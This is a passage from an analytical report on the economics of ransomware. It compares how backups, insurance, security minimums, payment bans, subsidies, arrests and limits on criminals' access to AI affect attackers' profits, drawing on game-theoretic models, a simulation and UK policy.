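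This happens because, in the model, a victim with a backup must try to restore from it before trying to crack the encryption, even though cracking is cheaper and he could start with it if he had no backup. Since he would first have to pay for an expensive and unreliable restoration, he is more willing to buy the key immediately, and the attacker can ask for more.

Real victims are not bound by such a rule. A company whose backup would take months to restore can ignore the backup and do whatever it would have done without one, so the backup may be useless, but it does not make paying the ransom more attractive.

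The condition probably fails often, because trying a free decryption tool costs almost nothing and restoring a company's systems always costs more. Backups are guaranteed to reduce the attacker's profit when the condition holds, but they can still reduce it when the condition fails. In the Dutch police records, victims with recoverable backups paid much less often, which also suggests that the reversal is rare.

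### Backups as a bargaining threat

In Yin, Sarabi and Liu's *Deterrence, Backup, or Insurance*, a backup can save a company money even if the company never uses it. The company first chooses how much to spend on protection, which makes attacks less likely to succeed, and on backups, which make recovery more likely to work. If an attack succeeds, the attacker sets the ransom. The company can pay at once, give up its data, or spend money trying to recover it and pay only if that fails.

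A company that wants only to minimise its average cost pays at once if the ransom is no more than the cost of trying to recover divided by the chance that recovery works. Suppose its data is worth $1 million and recovery works 80 per cent of the time. The company then pays a ransom below $1 million at once if it is no more than 1.25 times the cost of trying to recover.

| Cost of trying to recover | Attacker's best demand | Company's response | Attacker's average income per successful attack |
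|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1 million | Tries to recover, pays if that fails | $200,000 |
| $200,000 | $250,000 | Pays at once | $250,000 |
| $800,000 or more | $1 million | Pays at once | $1 million |

In the middle row every victim pays, yet the attacker earns three-quarters less than he would from a company without a backup. Here a backup lowers the payment size, x, but does not change the payment probability, q, so the share of victims who pay does not show its benefit. The Sophos survey of compromised backups is consistent with this, since victims with intact backups paid about half as much at the median.

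Making the backup more reliable helps less than making it quicker to use. If recovery worked 95 per cent of the time but still cost $200,000, the attacker could charge about $210,000. Even if the backup were perfect, he could still charge $200,000, because the company would save that much by not having to restore from it.

Yin and colleagues assume that launching an attack costs nothing, and AI is pushing the cost toward zero. Backups cannot deter attackers when attacks are free, but they still reduce what attackers earn. Yin and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows what the company's data is worth and what it would cost to recover. That was a strong assumption when criminals had to read stolen files themselves, but it is more realistic now that a language model can read them.

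Companies that dislike risk are more likely to pay the ransom immediately, because if they tried to recover and failed, they would pay for both the attempt and the ransom. They also have the most reason to buy insurance, which Yin and colleagues study in a second game. In their simulations, the insurer covers nearly all of a company's losses and security spending. Insured companies spend less on protection and almost nothing on backups, and attackers earn slightly more.

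The model probably exaggerates this effect. In the insurance game the attacker's demand is fixed, so having a backup no longer helps a company negotiate a lower ransom, and the backup loses much of its value. The insurer can subsidise backups but cannot refuse to cover a company that has none. A policy that required a successful test restoration would give companies another reason to keep backups, but the model leaves this out.

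### A simulation with 5,000 companies

*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulates 5,000 companies, 50 attackers and 200 insurers over many rounds. In each round, a company can invest in security, buy insurance or do neither, and each attacker picks 100 companies at random. He attacks only if he expects to profit and can afford the cost. At the start, companies stop 28 per cent of attacks on average, and attackers earn about $3 for every $1 they spend.

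With no rules, the companies lost everything in all 100 runs, although each chose whatever minimised its own expected loss. Most spent too little on security in the early rounds. Attackers made enough money from the weak companies to afford attacks on the strong ones.

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| No rules | Companies lose everything, mostly to attackers |
| Spend at least 1% of resources on security each round | Companies still lose everything, mostly through security spending |
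| Spend at least 2% | Attacks soon stop, and companies keep a sizeable part of their wealth |
| Compulsory insurance | Almost the same as no rules |
| Insurance sold without profit | More companies buy it, but they still lose everything |

Companies spent less in total under the 2 per cent rule than under the 1 per cent rule, because the attacks ended early. Within about ten rounds, companies were stopping more than 70 per cent of attacks, before the attackers had saved enough to continue. Under the 1 per cent rule, companies took about 600 rounds to reach that level, and by then the attackers had saved enough to continue.

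This result depends on attacks being expensive. Under the model's cost rule, attacking is worthwhile as long as the average company stops fewer than about 54 per cent of attacks. If AI cut the cost of an attack to a hundredth, companies would have to stop more than 99 per cent to deter attackers. On the model's curve relating spending to protection, they would need to have about 7 per cent of their resources invested in defence instead of about 2 per cent, counting what remains from earlier rounds. Attackers would also no longer need to save up for an attack.

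Hastings and Sethumadhavan do not treat the simulation as a forecast, and real companies have not lost everything. When they let companies' wealth grow by 1 per cent or more per round, that wealth outgrew the ransoms even though security spending fell to zero. They do not model backups separately, and every simulated company that fails to stop an attack pays the ransom. Their results therefore support a minimum standard for prevention, but one for backups only by analogy, because in both cases each company ignores how its spending benefits others.

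### What attackers can see

Whether a company's backup protects other companies depends on what attackers know when they choose a victim. Suppose half of 100 companies have a recoverable backup, and 10 per cent of those would pay a ransom, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. An attacker has time for 50 attempts, each costing $607, with Galinkin's success rate and lower payment figure.

If the attacker can tell which companies have backups, he attacks the 50 that don't and averages $45,402 per attempt. He would make the same if no company had backups, so the backups protect only their owners. If he can't tell, he attacks at random and averages $26,998, which is 41 per cent less. The backups then benefit every company by making ransomware less profitable.

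This difference is smaller when attacks are cheap. If AI lets the attacker make 100 attempts, he doesn't have to choose between companies with backups and companies without them. Those with backups still bring in $8,595 per attempt on average, so he attacks both, whether or not he can tell them apart. Displacement matters most when skilled labour is scarce.

Small companies are an exception. If the usual ransom is $10,000, attacking a company with a backup brings in $540 on average, so an attacker who spends $607 per attack would avoid the company if he knew it had a backup. If the attack cost him $42, he would go ahead anyway.

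There is no direct evidence on how well attackers can judge a company's backups in advance. From outside the network, they can probably use the company's size and industry to guess how good its backups are, but they cannot easily find out whether those backups work. Hastings and Sethumadhavan likewise assume that attackers know only the average level of security.

An intruder inside the network can learn much more by finding the backup server and reading the recovery plan. By then he has already paid for access and part of the intrusion, so he is more likely to attack the backup, steal data or adjust the ransom than to leave. Attackers would have little reason to believe a company that announces it has good backups, because a company without any could announce the same thing.

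### Other ways to reduce profit

Governments and companies can also influence the other quantities in the formula. The table starts from an attack cost of $607 and Galinkin's probabilities. The changes it shows are illustrative, and some would cost far more to achieve than others.

| Change | Quantity | Profit per attempt if victims pay $170,404 | Profit per attempt if victims pay $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
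| None | | $50,923 | $2,417 |
| Backups halve the payment probability | q | $25,158 | $905 |
| Prevention halves the success rate | s | $25,158 | $905 |
| A ban stops a fifth of payments | q | $40,617 | $1,812 |
| Limits on AI make the model cost ten times as much | c | $49,411 | $905 |
| Risk of arrest equivalent to $10,000 | c | $40,923 | −$7,583 |

Changes in the attack cost again matter mainly when the victim is small.

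#### Payment bans

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban ransom payments by public bodies, including schools, councils and hospitals, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the ban will be part of the National Security Bill, so it is not yet law. Other organisations will still be allowed to pay, but medium and large ones will have to report attacks.

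Ransomware victims in the UK will have 72 hours to make a first report and 28 days to make a second, according to Martin (2026), *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. The government has dropped an earlier plan to require victims not covered by the ban to give notice before paying, which would have let officials block some payments.

A ban on ransom payments can reduce the probability of payment further than backups can, because it also applies to victims whose backups fail. It can also stop victims from paying to keep stolen data private, as well as paying for decryption keys. Public bodies are a promising group for a ban, since state and local governments were among the most frequent payers in Sophos' 2026 survey.

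But a ban deters only attackers who know about it and can tell which victims it covers. A school is easy to recognise, but the government will not publish a full list of critical infrastructure. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim may pay, and a government spokesperson did not respond. An attacker who spends $607 per attempt may not bother to check. Almost every victim would also have to comply, because with an average ransom of $170,404, an attacker breaks even if about one victim in 150 pays in secret.

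Attackers who do recognise the covered organisations may move to others. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might*, an opinion article, predicts a shift towards private companies, suppliers and smaller firms with weaker defences. This shift is likely when attackers can make only a limited number of attempts, but if attempts are plentiful, private companies may be attacked just as often with or without the ban.

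A ban on ransom payments is also hard on victims who cannot recover without paying. Laszka and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose patients would suffer while it rebuilt its systems. Good backups therefore matter more under a ban, because victims no longer have the option of paying.

#### Backup subsidies

A subsidy reduces under-investment by making organisations pay less for backups that also benefit others. In the example by Laszka and colleagues, when u is 10, a subsidy covering 46 per cent of the cost would lead organisations to choose the level of backup investment that deters attacks. If u fell to 1, the subsidy would have to cover 97 per cent.

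Smaller subsidies would still reduce the attacker's income. In the model, halving the cost of backups raises backup effort by about 41 per cent and lowers the ransom by 29 per cent, however cheap attacks become. The main difficulty is that a government can easily pay for backups that don't work, so it would be better to pay for successful test restorations than for storage. The British plan includes £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use NCSC services and respond to attacks, but the Cabinet Office does not set any of it aside for backups.

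#### Prevention

Unlike backups, prevention guards against theft as well as encryption, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64 per cent. Those 20 attempts would cost $84,000 at Galinkin's price of $4,200 each and about $12,000 at $607 each. AI therefore makes partial protection easier to defeat by trying repeatedly, but repeated attempts to break into the network do not make an offline backup less reliable.

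#### Arrests and sanctions

AI only slightly reduces an attacker's risk of arrest, and that risk grows with the number of attacks. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent chance of arrest, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of being caught, and one who makes 100 has a 63 per cent chance. This could keep attackers from launching as many attacks as automation allows.

Arresting attackers works only where the police can reach them, and the Cabinet Office says most ransomware groups that attack Britain for money are based in Russia. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. Sanctions can make payment less likely by making it illegal to pay the people named, but Martin reports that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year.

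#### Limits on access to AI

Keeping criminals away from the best models raises the cost of an attack and may limit the number of attempts. In Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation, reducing the number of attacks per attacker was one of the most effective changes, although losses fell by a smaller percentage than attacks did. Restricting access may not work for long, because criminals can get access through resellers or wait for downloadable models to catch up.

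Even a temporary limit would make other defences more effective. In the model by Laszka and colleagues, the backup effort needed to deter attacks rises from 12.5 to 28.9 when the cost of attack effort falls from 1 to 0.1. Organisations could use the delay to improve their backups before attacks became cheaper still.
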